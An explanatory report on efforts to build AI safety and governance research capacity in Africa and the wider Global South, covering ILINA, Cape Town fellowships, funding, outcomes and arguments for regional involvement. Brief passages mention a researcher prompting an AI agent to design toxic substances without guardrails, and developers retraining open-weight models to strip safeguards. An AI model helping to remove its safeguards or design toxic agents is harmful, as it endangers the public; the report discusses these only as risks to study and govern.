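# Building AI safety and governance research capacity in the Global South

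## What is AI safety research capacity, and how much of it does the Global South have?

AI safety research is the study of how artificial intelligence systems cause harm and how to prevent it. AI governance research is the study of the laws, institutions, standards and agreements that shape how people build and use AI. Both fields are young, and most of the people in them live in a few cities in the United States and Britain. Since about 2022, several programmes have set out to train researchers in the Global South, a loose name for the lower- and middle-income countries of Africa, Asia and Latin America. The best documented programmes are African.

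Research capacity is what a place needs to produce its own research: trained people, experienced mentors to supervise them, institutions to employ them, money and computing power. A course can train people in a few months, but mentors need years of research experience, and neither group will stay long if nobody is hiring.

### The field and the way into it

Technical safety researchers work on the AI systems themselves. Some run safety evaluations, which test whether a system can cause, or tends to cause, a specified harm, such as helping a novice make a biological weapon. Others try to understand a model's internal workings, or to make its behaviour match what people intend (alignment). Governance researchers work out what governments and companies should do about the risks. For example, the 2025 research guide for junior fellows at ILINA, a training programme founded in Kenya, suggests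 topics such as how existing legal standards could help prevent an AI catastrophe, how to keep advanced AI from leading to large biological attacks, and how governments in the Global South can influence the direction of AI development.

Newcomers usually start with an introductory course, often online. Next comes a fellowship, which offers several months of paid, mentored research at a programme such as MATS for technical work or GovAI for governance. They then apply for jobs at AI companies, think tanks, universities or government bodies. According to *AI safety fieldbuilding*, a guide from the careers advice organisation 80,000 Hours, courses from one provider, BlueDot Impact, have reached more than 7,000 people. The guide also cites a survey of several hundred people in the field by Coefficient Giving, the field's largest funder. Over 60% of respondents named a particular training or community-building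 project as one of the most important factors in their choice of path. 80,000 Hours and Coefficient Giving both have a stake in such projects, so their figures call for some caution, but the route itself is not disputed.

80,000 Hours estimates that the number of people working full time to reduce risks from advanced AI grew from a few dozen in 2017 to over a thousand by 2025. Olson (2026), in *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t*, a newspaper column that relies on a rough estimate of staffing at AI companies, suggests that the people focused on making AI safe might fit on a single transatlantic flight, which would mean a few hundred. Any such count depends on who qualifies, and it can easily miss university researchers who work on safety problems without using the label. 80,000 Hours also reports that nearly 1,000 people from BlueDot's courses now hold full-time AI safety roles,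 which would be almost the entire field of 2025. Either the field has grown a good deal since then or the two numbers are based on different definitions. Still, the field seems to be small, on the order of a thousand people, so twenty new researchers in Nairobi would equal about 2% of the 2025 total.

The field is growing fastest at the junior level. Kairos and Constellation, two organisations that train and house people in the field, estimated that around 2,000 research fellows would go through programmes in 2026, which may well exceed the number of people the whole field employed a year earlier. Experienced staff are harder to find. Some jobs draw hundreds of applicants, few of whom have what the employer wants, and 80,000 Hours describes a field with many early-career people and few seasoned managers. Mentors are therefore scarce even in Berkeley, and a programme that starts in a city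 with no senior safety researchers has to bring them in from places that already have too few.

*There Should Be More AI Safety Hubs*, an essay arguing for a wider spread, places most AI safety talent in San Francisco, Berkeley, London, Oxford and Washington, with Boston, Toronto, New York, Singapore and Cambridge in a second tier. The list has no headcounts, so it doesn't show how uneven the distribution is. Many jobs require or heavily favour moving to one of these cities, which the essay treats as a problem for mid-career people with settled lives. Someone moving from Lagos or Lima may also need a visa. The essay looks for gaps using a map of North American technology workers, so its examples of cities that deserve a hub, including Seattle, Dallas and Montreal, are all in North America.

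### Two terms that shift

"AI safety" has a narrow meaning and a broad one. In the narrow sense, it concerns catastrophes that frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose systems of the day) could cause, such as mass death or the loss of human control over the systems. ILINA uses the narrow sense, and its guide equates the safety mission with preventing catastrophic or existential risks. The guide defines "highly capable AI" as AI that matches or exceeds people at almost all cognitive tasks.

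The broad sense adds the harms of systems already in use. *Toward an African Agenda for AI Safety* (Segun, Adams and colleagues, 2025), a white paper by 25 researchers and practitioners, takes this view. Its definition covers security, ethical, socioeconomic, environmental, technical and existential harms. It divides the risks into immediate and remote, and most of its examples are immediate, including doctored audio clips in Kenya's 2022 election, deepfakes of relatives in Ghanaian mobile-money scams, and call-centre jobs lost to chatbots. *Latin America in search of its stake in AI safety* describes the same emphasis in that region, where the mainstream conversation is about bias, labour, surveillance and dependence on foreign models, and debate about existential risk is only beginning.

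The broad and narrow senses of AI safety overlap more than the dispute over whose harms count suggests. In September 2025 the Global Center on AI Governance, the institute behind the white paper, held a webinar on the paper, which Research ICT Africa's *African perspectives are missing from AI safety* summarises. One speaker, Scott Timcke, said that "AI safety without justice is just safety for some." Another, Darlington Akogo of minoHealth AI, described a catastrophic-risk experiment in which he prompted an AI agent to design toxic substances without safety guardrails. But the choice of sense still affects estimates of capacity. A researcher in Accra who studies bias in automated lending counts as an AI safety researcher only in the broad sense, so Africa appears to have more capacity when that sense is used.

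The definition of "Global South" also varies. ILINA's guide excludes China and the "Asian Tigers", a group that includes Singapore and South Korea, whereas Cecil Abungu, the programme's founder, counted Singapore as a Global South country in a 2023 paper. Including Singapore makes the Global South's resources look less scarce, because it has a government AI safety institute and is on the list of second-tier cities above. African countries are included in every definition, so the figures that follow do not depend on which one is used.

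### What is scarce in Africa

Computing power is the best-measured shortage. A Brookings Institution essay on AI safety research in Africa cites a survey of African data scientists on the platform Zindi. Only 1% had graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips that run most AI work, on their own premises. Another 4% paid for GPUs through the cloud, and most of that group could afford no more than $1,000 a month, which the essay equates with about two hours a day on an old Nvidia A100 chip. The other 95% used ordinary laptops or free online tools with tight limits.

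The essay also puts the cost of an A100 at 22% of yearly GDP per person in South Africa, 69% in Senegal and 75% in Kenya. Its price figures are less reliable than its access figures. Two hours a day for $1,000 a month is nearly $17 an hour, several times the usual rent for one A100, and 75% of Kenya's GDP per person is around $1,500, far less than the chip costs to buy. The finding that 95% of these data scientists had no dependable GPU doesn't depend on either price.

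Segun and colleagues cite an estimate that Africa hosts less than 1% of the world's supercomputers and 2% of its data centres. They say this makes it hard for African groups to run complex automated evaluations of frontier models, which are a core part of what many AI safety institutes do. Some kinds of research are less affected. Legal research, for example, doesn't need GPUs, which may be one reason for a new programme to begin with governance.

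Researchers also need access to the models, and developers decide who gets it. According to the Brookings essay, Sienka Dounia, a technical researcher at ILINA, said in January 2025 that requests for access met with scepticism.

Access to electricity and the internet varies widely across Africa. In 2022 only 51.5% of people in sub-Saharan Africa had access to electricity. Countries there average 87 blackouts a year, compared with one in North America, and fewer than 13% of people are online in South Sudan, Burundi and the Central African Republic. These averages are probably a better guide to who gets the chance to become a researcher than to working conditions in a funded office in Nairobi or Cape Town, where researchers with a laptop and a good connection can use rented computers abroad. Blackouts, however, interrupt work in those offices too.

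Thiga (2026) reports in *Shaping the national discourse on artificial intelligence* that foreign grants and multinational companies supply most of the funding for AI research in Kenya. Across Africa, AI funding goes mainly to applications in health, farming and education, which are also government priorities. Safety researchers therefore have to compete with these applications for funding or look for a specialist donor overseas.

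Staff and institutions are harder to measure. Neither the Brookings essay nor the white paper counts the AI safety researchers who live in Africa. Segun and colleagues say only that diaspora experts, civil society and academia carry out much of the work, and the essay adds that cost and strict visa rules keep African developers out of networks where researchers share knowledge. Digital Watch's *Towards a Safer South Launching the Global South AI Safety Research Network* (2026) records the launch of a Global South Network for Trustworthy AI at the India AI Impact Summit in February 2026, where Urvashi Aneja of the research group Digital Futures Lab spoke of low institutional capacity across the Global South. Such a network can bring existing researchers together but does not by itself employ more of them.

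### What African governments have in place

The most-quoted figure on Africa's position comes from an August 2025 paper by Segun and colleagues, which reports that only 26.8% of the African states measured (11 of 41) showed any concrete activity on the safety, accuracy or reliability of AI. The data come from the Global Index on Responsible AI, which surveyed 138 countries on 19 topics, including "Safety, Accuracy and Reliability". For each country, the index looked for government frameworks, government actions, and initiatives by non-state actors, and a country with evidence of at least one counted as active. Africa had the lowest average score of any region on this topic, and Kenya was the only African country with evidence of all three.

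The index's standard for "concrete" was low. Part of its evidence for Kenya is a passage in the country's Digital Masterplan that only calls for a future national plan to ensure that AI systems are safe and secure. But a new count would probably give a higher share, because the index collected its data between November 2021 and November 2023. That was too early to include, for example, the section on safety and security in the AI policy framework that South Africa released for comment in 2024. The index also measures policy activity on safety in the broad sense, so a country could score well without having anyone who can evaluate a frontier model.

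The paper's other main finding concerns that gap. When the paper was written, no African country had a dedicated AI safety institute, a body that tests advanced AI systems and advises government on their risks. The paper proposes a five-point plan. The first point is a policy approach built on the human rights of the people most exposed to harm. The second is an AI safety institute that would test models developed in Africa, study risks in the region, and try to secure enough computing power to evaluate frontier systems. The third is public education about AI through open online courses and school curricula. The fourth is an early-warning system for deepfakes and coordinated disinformation, with benchmarks in more than 25 African languages. The fifth is a yearly African Union forum on AI safety and security, with an initial mandate of at least ten years. Only the institute and the language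 benchmarks would add much research capacity directly, and the plan doesn't estimate the cost of either.

Kenya belongs to the International Network of AI Safety Institutes but has no institute of its own. It joined at the network's launch in San Francisco in November 2024, represented by its technology envoy, Philip Thigo. Kenya News Agency's *Ambassador Thigo Leads Kenya’s Participation in Historic AI Safety Network Launch* lists the other members as Australia, Canada, France, Japan, South Korea, Singapore, the European Union, the United Kingdom and the United States. According to Segun and colleagues, all of these had already set up an institute. Kenya Daily Monitor's *Kenya Leads Africa's Participation in The International AI Safety Network Launch* describes the network as also including "government mandated offices" that facilitate AI safety, which presumably explains how Kenya qualified.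 Membership gives Kenya a voice in joint work on testing methods but does not supply anyone to do the testing.

Two years later, Kenya's standing abroad looks much the same. Opoku's *What Kenya gets right on AI governance* still describes it as the only African country among the founding members. More has changed at home. A bill introduced in the Senate in February 2026 would create an AI commissioner's office (The Standard, *Kenya must act now to secure its future in Artificial Intelligence*), and a cabinet committee was set up on 30 June to steer national AI strategy (CIPIT, *The Standing Cabinet Committee on Artificial Intelligence*). In September, Capital FM's *Kenya to lead African AI safety initiative* (2026) reported that Kenya was working on a declaration on AI safety cooperation with Australia, Britain and others, with particular attention to children. None of these is a testing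 institute, and neither is the national AI agency that Rwanda approved in June, which Whitehead's *Rwanda Approves National AI Agency* (2026) presents as a general AI body.

The nearest thing to an African AI safety institute at the end of 2026 is in Eswatini. On 27 October, its standards authority and AICE Africa, an AI organisation, launched an AI Safety and Standards Centre of Excellence, according to allAfrica's *Eswatini, Aice Africa to Establish Ai Safety Centre* (2026). The centre plans to build a laboratory to assess AI systems against international standards while taking account of African languages, data and infrastructure. Its first task is to modernise the standards authority's own operations, and training for auditors and regulators will come later. It cannot offer certification until it has validated test methods, qualified staff and accreditation. Its founders talk about evaluating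 the systems that African businesses and public services use, which is useful but far from testing frontier models for catastrophic risks. Outside government, research groups such as ILINA and the African Hub at the University of Cape Town currently provide most of the training.

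## How do the training programmes work, and what have they produced?

ILINA began as a research fellowship on effective altruism and longtermism rather than AI, open to advanced undergraduates and recent graduates from English-speaking Africa. Open Philanthropy, the American grant-maker now called Coefficient Giving, recommended a grant of $294,000 to Cecil Abungu for the fellowship. Effective altruism is a movement that uses evidence and argument to work out how to do the most good with a given amount of money or time. Longtermism is the view, common in that movement, that improving the far future is one of the most important moral tasks, since most of the people who will ever live may live then. Longtermists therefore worry about catastrophes that could cut that future short, and Open Philanthropy made the grant as part of its effort to enlarge the community of people trying to prevent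 them.

### ILINA's five rounds

The ILINA Program ran its first two rounds in 2022 and 2023. For 2024, it offered undergraduates a 12-week seminar, either in Nairobi or online. Recent graduates could apply for the fellowship, in which they would attend the same seminar and then work on a research project from early September to late November. Fellows had a mentor, worked on the project for at least 20 hours a week, and received $3,500. They could choose to work on AI governance, technical alignment, animal welfare, or pandemics and other biological risks.

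By 2025 ILINA's website mentioned only AI safety as the programme's purpose. The 2026 round, the programme's fifth, had a governance track and, for people who can program in Python, a technical track. According to *Junior Research Fellowship*, a listing on the effective altruism movement's website, weekly seminars ran from April to June and project work from August to November, mostly online. The stipend rose to $5,000, but the project phase grew from about three months to about four. At the minimum of 20 hours a week, both rounds paid $14 to $15 an hour for project work.

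ILINA's narrowing to AI suggests that its agenda came more from a general theory about which problems matter most, which its first funder shared, than from requests by African governments or universities. Many effective altruists turned towards AI in the same years. The narrowing may also have had a practical reason, since a small staff can hardly supervise projects on farm animals, pandemics and liability law equally well.

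Within AI, though, the programme has shifted towards questions about Africa and the wider Global South. ILINA's 2025 guide invited research on how to make governments in the Global South more concerned about existential risks, which treats those governments mainly as an audience to persuade. The 2026 list, ILINA Program's *ILINA 5.0. JRF Areas of Interest (Governance Track)*, has seven themes. The first is African AI policymaking, in which fellows turn evidence, such as test results and data on AI's effects in African countries, into advice for policymakers. Two more themes concern the Global South directly. One is how countries that borrow from European Union AI law should adapt it to their own capacity and safety goals. The other is threat modelling, which means mapping how frontier AI could cause harms in the Global South that would not otherwise occur.

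A researcher in Boston could work just as easily on the other four themes, which are whistleblower protection, tests for misuse, AI agents (systems that plan and carry out tasks with little supervision), and the application of existing legal doctrines to large harms from AI. The whistleblowing theme includes the question of what counts as a "reasonable belief" in a danger when experts disagree about it. In the misuse theme, fellows design and run tests of whether AI systems could help with manipulation, censorship or chemical hazards.

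Most of the list is legal, which fits the founder's background. The staff profile *Cecil Abungu*, from the AI law research institute LawAI, lists law degrees from Strathmore in Nairobi and from Harvard, followed by doctoral study at Cambridge. When mentors are scarce, the subjects a programme can offer depend heavily on who is available to teach.

ILINA has also tried to raise its fellows' pay. On Manifund, a public website for funding requests, it asked for money to give each junior fellow $12,000, which it described as in line with other fellowships on existential risk from AI. That is more than double the $5,000 advertised for 2026. A reviewer approved the request, and Abungu then asked how to have the funds sent to the charity that handles ILINA's money, so at least some money seems to have arrived. Neither this request nor the 2024 call gives the number of fellows, so it is impossible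 to work out what ILINA spends per fellow or what share of fellows stay in the field.

### Where its researchers went

ILINA told applicants in 2024 that its alumni had gone on to the GovAI research fellowship, the AI Futures Fellowship and a training programme in animal advocacy, but it gave no totals. Public records give more detail about a few people, who are probably among the most successful.

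In March 2025, Mark Gitau was a law student at Strathmore. Gitau's undergraduate thesis, *Legally Mandated Pre-Deployment Evaluations* (2025), argued that African countries should legally require safety tests of medical AI that fit local conditions. Eleven months later, Gitau and eight co-authors made the case for testing whether frontier AI could cause severe harm in ways specific to Africa, in *Assessing the Case for Africa-Centric AI Safety Evaluations* (Ireri, Abungu and colleagues, 2026). That is quick progress, but Abungu both supervised the thesis and was a lead author of the paper, and Gitau thanks Abungu in the acknowledgements without mentioning ILINA. It is therefore hard to say how much the fellowship added to what a good university supervisor would have done anyway.

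The paper's first author, Gathoni Ireri, came from a different discipline. Tech Policy Press' contributor profile, *Gathoni Ireri*, lists a psychology degree from USIU-Africa, another Kenyan university, and posts at ILINA and the University of Cape Town.

Michelle Malonza and Sumaya Nur Adan wrote a paper with Abungu in 2023 on the part Global South countries could play in governing catastrophic risks from AI. Malonza, who has a law degree, became a research associate at ILINA and held an AI Futures fellowship. She later worked at Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) on an OpenAI-funded project about how democracies can safely build AI into critical infrastructure, according to CSER's *Michelle Malonza*.

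Adan's later career has been mostly in Britain. Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Sumaya Nur Adan* lists a summer fellowship at GovAI, a post advising the British government on AI risk and an affiliation with the Oxford initiative. Adan also co-wrote *The Future of the AI Summit Series* (2026) with GovAI's director of policy and research, the founding director of a Beijing institute for AI safety, and others. ILINA is only partly responsible for this career. University of Cambridge's *Sumaya Adan*, written before Adan began a master's degree there, already mentions work at the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk and the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots.

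These careers make it hard to decide what a programme like ILINA should count as success. A post in Oxford or London is a sign of quality, and it puts someone who knows East Africa in a place where people make decisions about AI. It also takes an experienced researcher away from a region with very few people who can mentor the next group. Gitau and Ireri have stayed attached to African institutions so far, but they are earlier in their careers. Remote work reduces the loss a little. Abungu coordinates ILINA while studying at Cambridge, so mentors who move abroad can still supervise fellows in Nairobi.

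### Cape Town: a fellowship and a university hub

AI Safety South Africa, a non-profit in Cape Town, runs a more international programme, the Cooperative AI Research Fellowship. It lasted three months, from January to April 2026. Cooperative AI is the study of how AI systems and people with different goals can work together, and of what goes wrong when many AI systems interact. Fellows could also study gradual disempowerment, the idea that people might lose control of their societies bit by bit as AI does more of the work, without a sudden takeover.

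The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Africa's First Cooperative AI Fellowship Draws to a Successful Close* reports that the fellowship took 10 people, about 1% of applicants. They came from South Africa, Sudan, China, India, Brazil, Singapore, the United States and Switzerland. Only two of these countries are African, and the foundation doesn't say how many fellows came from each. The organisers intended the fellowship to be international. Their funding request, Manifund's *Fund a Fellow for the Cooperative AI Research Fellowship*, says they wanted Cape Town to be both a way into the field for Africans and a global hub that would be cheaper than London or Berkeley and easier to enter for researchers with visa problems.

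Fellows received $3,000 a month plus accommodation, workday meals and travel, according to *Cooperative AI Research Fellowship*, a listing for applicants. That is $9,000 in cash over the programme, compared with ILINA's $5,000 for a longer period of part-time work. The mentors included researchers from Google DeepMind, MIT, Carnegie Mellon and the University of Toronto. None of the mentors the foundation names works at an African institution. Local staff provided day-to-day research guidance and career coaching. One of them, Claude Formanek, was a doctoral student at the University of Cape Town. This arrangement lets the programme run despite the shortage of senior researchers, and it may reduce that shortage if people like Formanek go on to lead their own projects.

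The fellows presented their work to more than 80 guests at a closing event. Oscar Duys and Joseph Low had built Habermolt, a tool for studying whether AI agents can draw out people's views and represent them faithfully in a group discussion. Omer Abead presented a benchmark for whether agents know when it is appropriate to share private information with other agents. Akash Kundu worked on the theory of when agents cooperate because they are similar to one another. These are credible early research projects, and none is specific to Africa. During the fellowship, AI Safety South Africa also held a workshop with Stellenbosch University's Policy Innovation Lab, where local academics could meet the fellows.

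The University of Cape Town's second, more permanent project is the African Hub on AI Safety, Peace and Security. The university launched it with the Global Center on AI Governance on 28 September 2025, as TechAfrica News' *University of Cape Town Launches Landmark African Hub for AI Safety* (2025) reported. The Hub uses "AI safety" in a broad sense. The UCT AI Initiative, which leads the Hub, particularly emphasises harms to women and girls from AI-generated images and disinformation. AI4D's *Launch of the African Hub on AI Safety, Peace and Security* (2025) also describes a separate strand of work on defending AI systems against deliberate attack.

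Unlike the fellowships, the Hub can offer degrees and university posts. Its plans include two honours-level courses (honours is a fourth year of study in South Africa), a curriculum in AI diplomacy for officials, workshops on testing AI systems and quarterly hackathons. It lists positions for 15 honours students, four master's students and one doctoral student. These numbers could matter in a field this small, but most of the students will need several more years before they can supervise others. The university is also starting an African Compute Initiative to share GPUs with researchers at other African universities. Jonathan Shock, who directs the university's AI work, announced the plan at a roundtable in February 2026, recorded in Digital Watch Observatory's *Toward Collective Action* (2026). If the initiative works, it would ease the computing shortage that keeps many African researchers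 out of technical work.

The Hub and ILINA overlap a good deal. Four of the five ILINA researchers who co-wrote the 2026 paper on evaluations, including Gitau and Ireri, also listed the Hub as an affiliation. Adding up the output of African programmes could therefore count the same paper twice.

### Prizes, reading groups and placements

The Centre for AI Security and Access works on how to give more countries access to advanced AI without making dangerous systems easier to misuse. Joanna Wiaterek is a co-founder, according to Tech Policy Press' *Joanna Wiaterek*, and a reader's comment under a Nigerian organiser's essay describes the centre as Adan's as well. In 2026 the centre ran an Africa AI Safety Prize. AI4D's *Africa AI Safety Prize Competition* announced two tracks, one for community monitoring of AI harms and one for safety tests suited to African conditions. The prize money was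 $10,000. Opportunities for Youth (2026) gives the split as $5,000, $3,000 and $2,000, with mentoring for the winners.

First prize was worth the same as an ILINA fellowship. A prize costs little to run and can help organisers find people whom fellowship programmes have missed, but entrants must do the work before they know whether they will be paid. Prizes therefore suit people who already have a job or a university place.

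The least selective groups take anyone. AI Safety Hub Nigeria runs student-led hubs that require no prior expertise, along with reading groups and talks, and it is trying to build links with established programmes such as MATS so that its members can move on to them. *The AI Safety Conversation Is Missing 1.4 Billion People*, an essay by the Nigerian organiser, describes a similar course for researchers and officials, most of whom had never encountered the idea of catastrophic risk from AI. It also claims that the people doing AI safety work in Africa "can be counted on two hands". That is too low, since the ILINA paper and the Cape Town programmes alone involve more people, and the organiser later acknowledged in the comments that more was going on than outsiders could see. The complaint that such groups have almost no funding is more plausible.

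*AI Safety Nepal*, a funding request on Manifund, proposed a five-week in-person course in which students and professionals would discuss a standard textbook in groups of five and then develop projects. The three to five most promising projects would get mentoring and computing power after the course. Unlike the Cape Town model, which spends heavily on ten people chosen from about a thousand, this plan spreads a little support widely and selects people for further support only after seeing their work. That seems sensible in a country where few people have had a chance to show ability in the subject.

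Impact Academy's Global AI Safety Fellowship solves the mentor problem by taking trainees to mentors instead of trying to build a local institution. According to YouthHubAfrica, it recruits people with strong technical backgrounds from around the world, puts them through four to six weeks of selection, and places them with leading safety organisations for three to six months. It may well be the best option on this list for a talented individual, but the benefit to their home country depends on whether they later return or work with people there.

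### Who pays

All the funders these programmes name are foreign, and they fall roughly into two groups. One group, philanthropists who worry about catastrophic risk, supports the fellowships. ILINA received a grant from Open Philanthropy and appealed for funds on Manifund. For the Cape Town fellowship, the Cooperative AI Foundation pledged $100,000 and the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund gave $30,000. The Survival and Flourishing Fund also gave money, and the cloud company Lambda donated computing time. Open Philanthropy also gave AI Safety South Africa $117,000 for general costs.

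Government money goes mainly to the African Hub. Canada's International Development Research Centre and Britain's Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office fund it through AI4D, a programme for AI research in developing countries. Britain's AI Security Institute has also awarded AI Safety South Africa $134,000 for research on the science of evaluations.

The two groups of funders define safety differently, which probably explains much of the difference in emphasis between ILINA and the Hub. The researchers still work together, however. The 2026 paper on evaluations addresses harms on the scale of thousands of deaths, and British and Canadian development money supported Shock's share of the work. The programmes' dependence on foreign funders is a larger worry. If funders in San Francisco, London or Ottawa changed their priorities, most of these programmes could close, and none has named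 an African funder that could take over.

### Outputs and evidence of effect

Outputs such as papers, fellowships and jobs show that a programme attracted capable people and kept them working. Showing that the programme had an effect would require knowing what those people would have done without it. This is hardest to establish for selective programmes, because someone chosen from 100 applicants for a place in Cape Town might have found a way into the field anyway.

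The closest thing to a measured effect comes from Condor Camp South Africa, a training camp for 24 people in November 2024. The organisers surveyed participants before and after the camp and reported the results on Manifund. AI safety career goals rose by 12%, and the number of participants who saw their lack of knowledge as a barrier fell by 28%. A third of the participants, or about eight people, applied for entry-level positions. All of them passed the first screening, and about two reached the later stages. About six participants were working on local infrastructure for the field, including new student groups at two universities. However, a 12% change in a group of 24 is about three people, answers given at the end of an enjoyable camp tend to be optimistic, and the report has no comparison group.

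The published summaries from ILINA, the Cape Town fellowship and the African Hub have none either. The Cooperative AI Foundation links to a separate impact report on the fellowship, but it was published within about two months of the closing event, too soon to show where the fellows will be working in a year or two. The Hub's outcomes page, also from the UCT AI Initiative, lists "6+" publications, more than 20 researchers trained and influence on policy in at least two African countries. It doesn't name the publications or the countries, and the figures look more like targets than results.

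AI Safety South Africa could easily improve on this because it has a list of more than 1,000 applicants. It could follow those who narrowly missed a place and compare how many of them entered the field with how many fellows did. Ten fellows are too few for a firm answer, but several programmes could pool their data.

There is some evidence about influence on other researchers and on governments. *Intelligent Cause Prioritisation?* (Iluobe and Selvan, 2026) cites the ILINA paper on evaluations, so someone outside the team has used it. The circle of researchers is small, though, as Shock and Chinasa Okolo co-wrote the ILINA paper and also commented on a draft of the paper that cites it.

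Iluobe and Selvan read 35 speeches and statements by African governments and the African Union from 2023 to 2026, together with national AI strategies and policy frameworks from 13 countries. Every government presented AI as a route to development. The risks they discussed were mostly disinformation, privacy, bias, cybersecurity and lost jobs, and they gave little attention to the risks of increasingly capable frontier systems, ILINA's main concern. These findings suggest that any effect the programmes have had on governments is still small, but they aren't a fair test. The programmes have trained few people, some of them only since 2025, and the sample leaves out some material because of translation problems. Morocco, where none of the programmes described here is based, emphasised the risks of advanced AI more than any other country in the sample.

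Kenya, where ILINA has worked the longest, scored fairly well on safety in general. But at the February 2026 roundtable, which Malonza helped to moderate, Kenya's technology envoy, Philip Thigo, said the real existential threats to Africa were immediate ones, to democracy, social harmony and human agency. He also said that some scientists should study rogue AI.

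## Does making AI safe require researchers from the Global South?

Supporters of these programmes argue that AI safety needs researchers from the Global South, even if the results so far are modest. Some argue on grounds of legitimacy that people should have a say in the rules they live under. Others argue that countries outside the usual centres could help global rules on AI succeed or fail. A newer argument is that local knowledge matters, because a test designed in California may miss harm in Kenya. These three arguments would apply even if organisations in Berkeley and London had all the researchers they wanted, unlike the argument that the field is missing talented people.

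### Legitimacy

The South Centre's *Statement to the First Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2026) argues on behalf of developing countries that a few large economies should not decide alone how the world governs AI. Okolo and Raji (2026) write in *The Global Majority in International AI Governance* that most countries in Africa, Asia and Latin America had no part in creating frameworks such as the EU's AI Act and the OECD's principles on AI. But European rules tend to spread abroad, so a company in Accra may have to follow rules that Ghana had no say in.

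This is a good reason to give those countries a say, but it doesn't follow that anyone should train researchers. Formally, most governments already have a say. Delegations from 163 countries attended the first UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026, according to CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published*. But attending helps little if delegates have nobody to advise them. At the February 2026 roundtable that Digital Watch Observatory recorded, Thigo, the Kenyan envoy, said that public-sector colleagues think AI is ChatGPT and aren't thinking about safety at all. Someone has to read the technical evidence, work out what it means for Kenya and brief the minister, and a trained local researcher is well placed to do it.

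But researchers cannot supply this legitimacy. Nobody elected them, the programmes choose who gets in, and most of the money comes from abroad. They also cannot easily claim to speak for public opinion. At the same roundtable, Mark Gaffley of the Global Center on AI Governance reported a national survey in which nearly 75% of South Africans knew very little about AI. He inferred that African populations may be some way from being able to define what they want from AI. Researchers in London have no mandate from the British public either. Still, adding a few Kenyans to the research community in Berkeley would make that community more diverse, but it would not make its decisions more democratic.

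A researcher comes closer to having a mandate by working for a body that answers to governments. *Building regional capacity for AI safety and security in Africa*, a Brookings brief by Wiaterek, Abungu and Okolo (2025), proposed arranging this through the Africa AI Council, an initiative of Smart Africa, an alliance of 40 African countries. The council would first convene a temporary working group of African AI safety experts to develop a common regional position and represent the council at international meetings. A permanent task force would then check that AI systems used across the continent meet safety standards. A regional body could start sooner than national ones, which might take a year or two to build.

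The brief overstates Africa's exclusion from the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, which Kenya had joined six months earlier. It also names Abungu's own ILINA among the organisations to build on, so Abungu has a stake in the proposal. The council is a larger problem. It exists mainly to promote an African AI industry, and Wiaterek and colleagues themselves expect it to avoid heavy regulation, so it may not welcome warnings. Even so, the working group would do more for legitimacy than another fellowship, because governments could accept or reject its advice.

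### Influence

Abungu, Malonza and Adan (2023) argue in *Can Apparent Bystanders Distinctively Shape an Outcome?* that some countries that don't build frontier AI, such as India, Singapore and Brazil, could still change the odds of a global catastrophe. Three of their four claims concern how companies build AI, and the fourth concerns diplomacy.

The paper starts with computing. By 2023 India had built 18 supercomputers under a national programme, the best of which ranked 75th in the world. Amazon and Microsoft had each announced plans for more than a gigawatt of data-centre capacity there over ten years. If companies trained dangerous systems in countries like India, the host government could inspect the data centres and penalise anyone who failed to report a large training run. The paper conceded that OpenAI had trained GPT-4 in Iowa and that American regulation was probably the main way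 to control the leading companies. The argument looks weaker now, because TNW's *UN’s first global AI science panel warns the window to govern the* (2026) reports that two countries hold roughly 90% of the computing power behind the leading AI systems. These are probably the United States and China, which would leave about a tenth for the rest of the world. India could still host important training runs if Amazon and Microsoft build what they announced, but this gives most African governments no leverage.

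The next claim is about the raters in reinforcement learning from human feedback, who compare a model's answers so that the company can use their preferences to adjust the model. Companies have sent much of this kind of work to low-wage countries. Sama, whose workers in Kenya labelled data for OpenAI, reportedly paid around $13 to $16 a day. Abungu and colleagues suggested that governments could raise wages or taxes in the industry, which would make highly capable AI more expensive to build. They admitted that large companies might simply pay the extra cost. They also suggested that aid and loan conditions could persuade governments to impose the tax, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that these countries should decide for themselves.

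Another problem is that human feedback makes models safer, and a company facing higher costs might use less of it. According to the paper, the claim would also fail if methods without human raters took over. This has partly happened, as developers now rely heavily on feedback from other AI models and on tasks that a computer can mark, such as mathematics and coding. Kenyan raters still have a good case for better pay, but paying them more would hardly slow frontier AI.

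The paper's claim about open models has held up best. When a company publishes a model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, other developers can retrain it on modest hardware, and some may remove its safeguards. The paper's examples in 2023 included Vicuna, a chatbot made by training Meta's LLaMA model on 70,000 ChatGPT conversations. Open models are now far more capable, and Ireri and colleagues estimate that the equipment to run a mid-size one costs $4,500 to $9,000. Abungu and colleagues want anyone who modifies the most advanced models to assess the risks and report them to a government agency. The agency would need staff who can judge these reports, which is a direct reason to train people in Bangalore or Nairobi, though it applies equally to Warsaw. A careless developer can also do the same damage from any country without the rule.

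Diplomacy matters most for Africa, whose governments have little computing power but 54 votes at the United Nations. The paper relies here on precedents, such as the 2015 negotiations over the Paris climate agreement. India, the world's third-largest carbon emitter, argued there that rich countries had the greater historical responsibility and should make the deepest cuts. Under the final text, developed countries should lead with absolute emissions targets for their whole economies, while developing countries are only encouraged to move towards such targets.

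The other main precedent concerns medicines. A 1994 trade agreement required countries to protect patents, including those on drugs, for at least 20 years. As HIV/AIDS spread through countries such as South Africa and Brazil, African governments and their allies pressed for a reading of the agreement that put public health first. In November 2001 the members of the World Trade Organization confirmed at Doha that a government could license other firms to make a patented drug without the owner's consent. A decision in 2003 let countries without factories to make such drugs import the copies.

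Poorer countries can change global rules, but in both cases they won looser obligations for themselves, whereas AI safety would need them to help impose strict obligations on others. India also had unusual bargaining power in Paris, because a climate deal without a major emitter would have achieved much less. No African country has similar bargaining power over frontier AI. The paper's nuclear examples are closer to the AI case. South Africa gave up its own weapons and became an influential advocate for disarmament, and non-aligned states pressed for a fairer balance in the non-proliferation treaty, but the nuclear powers still have their weapons.

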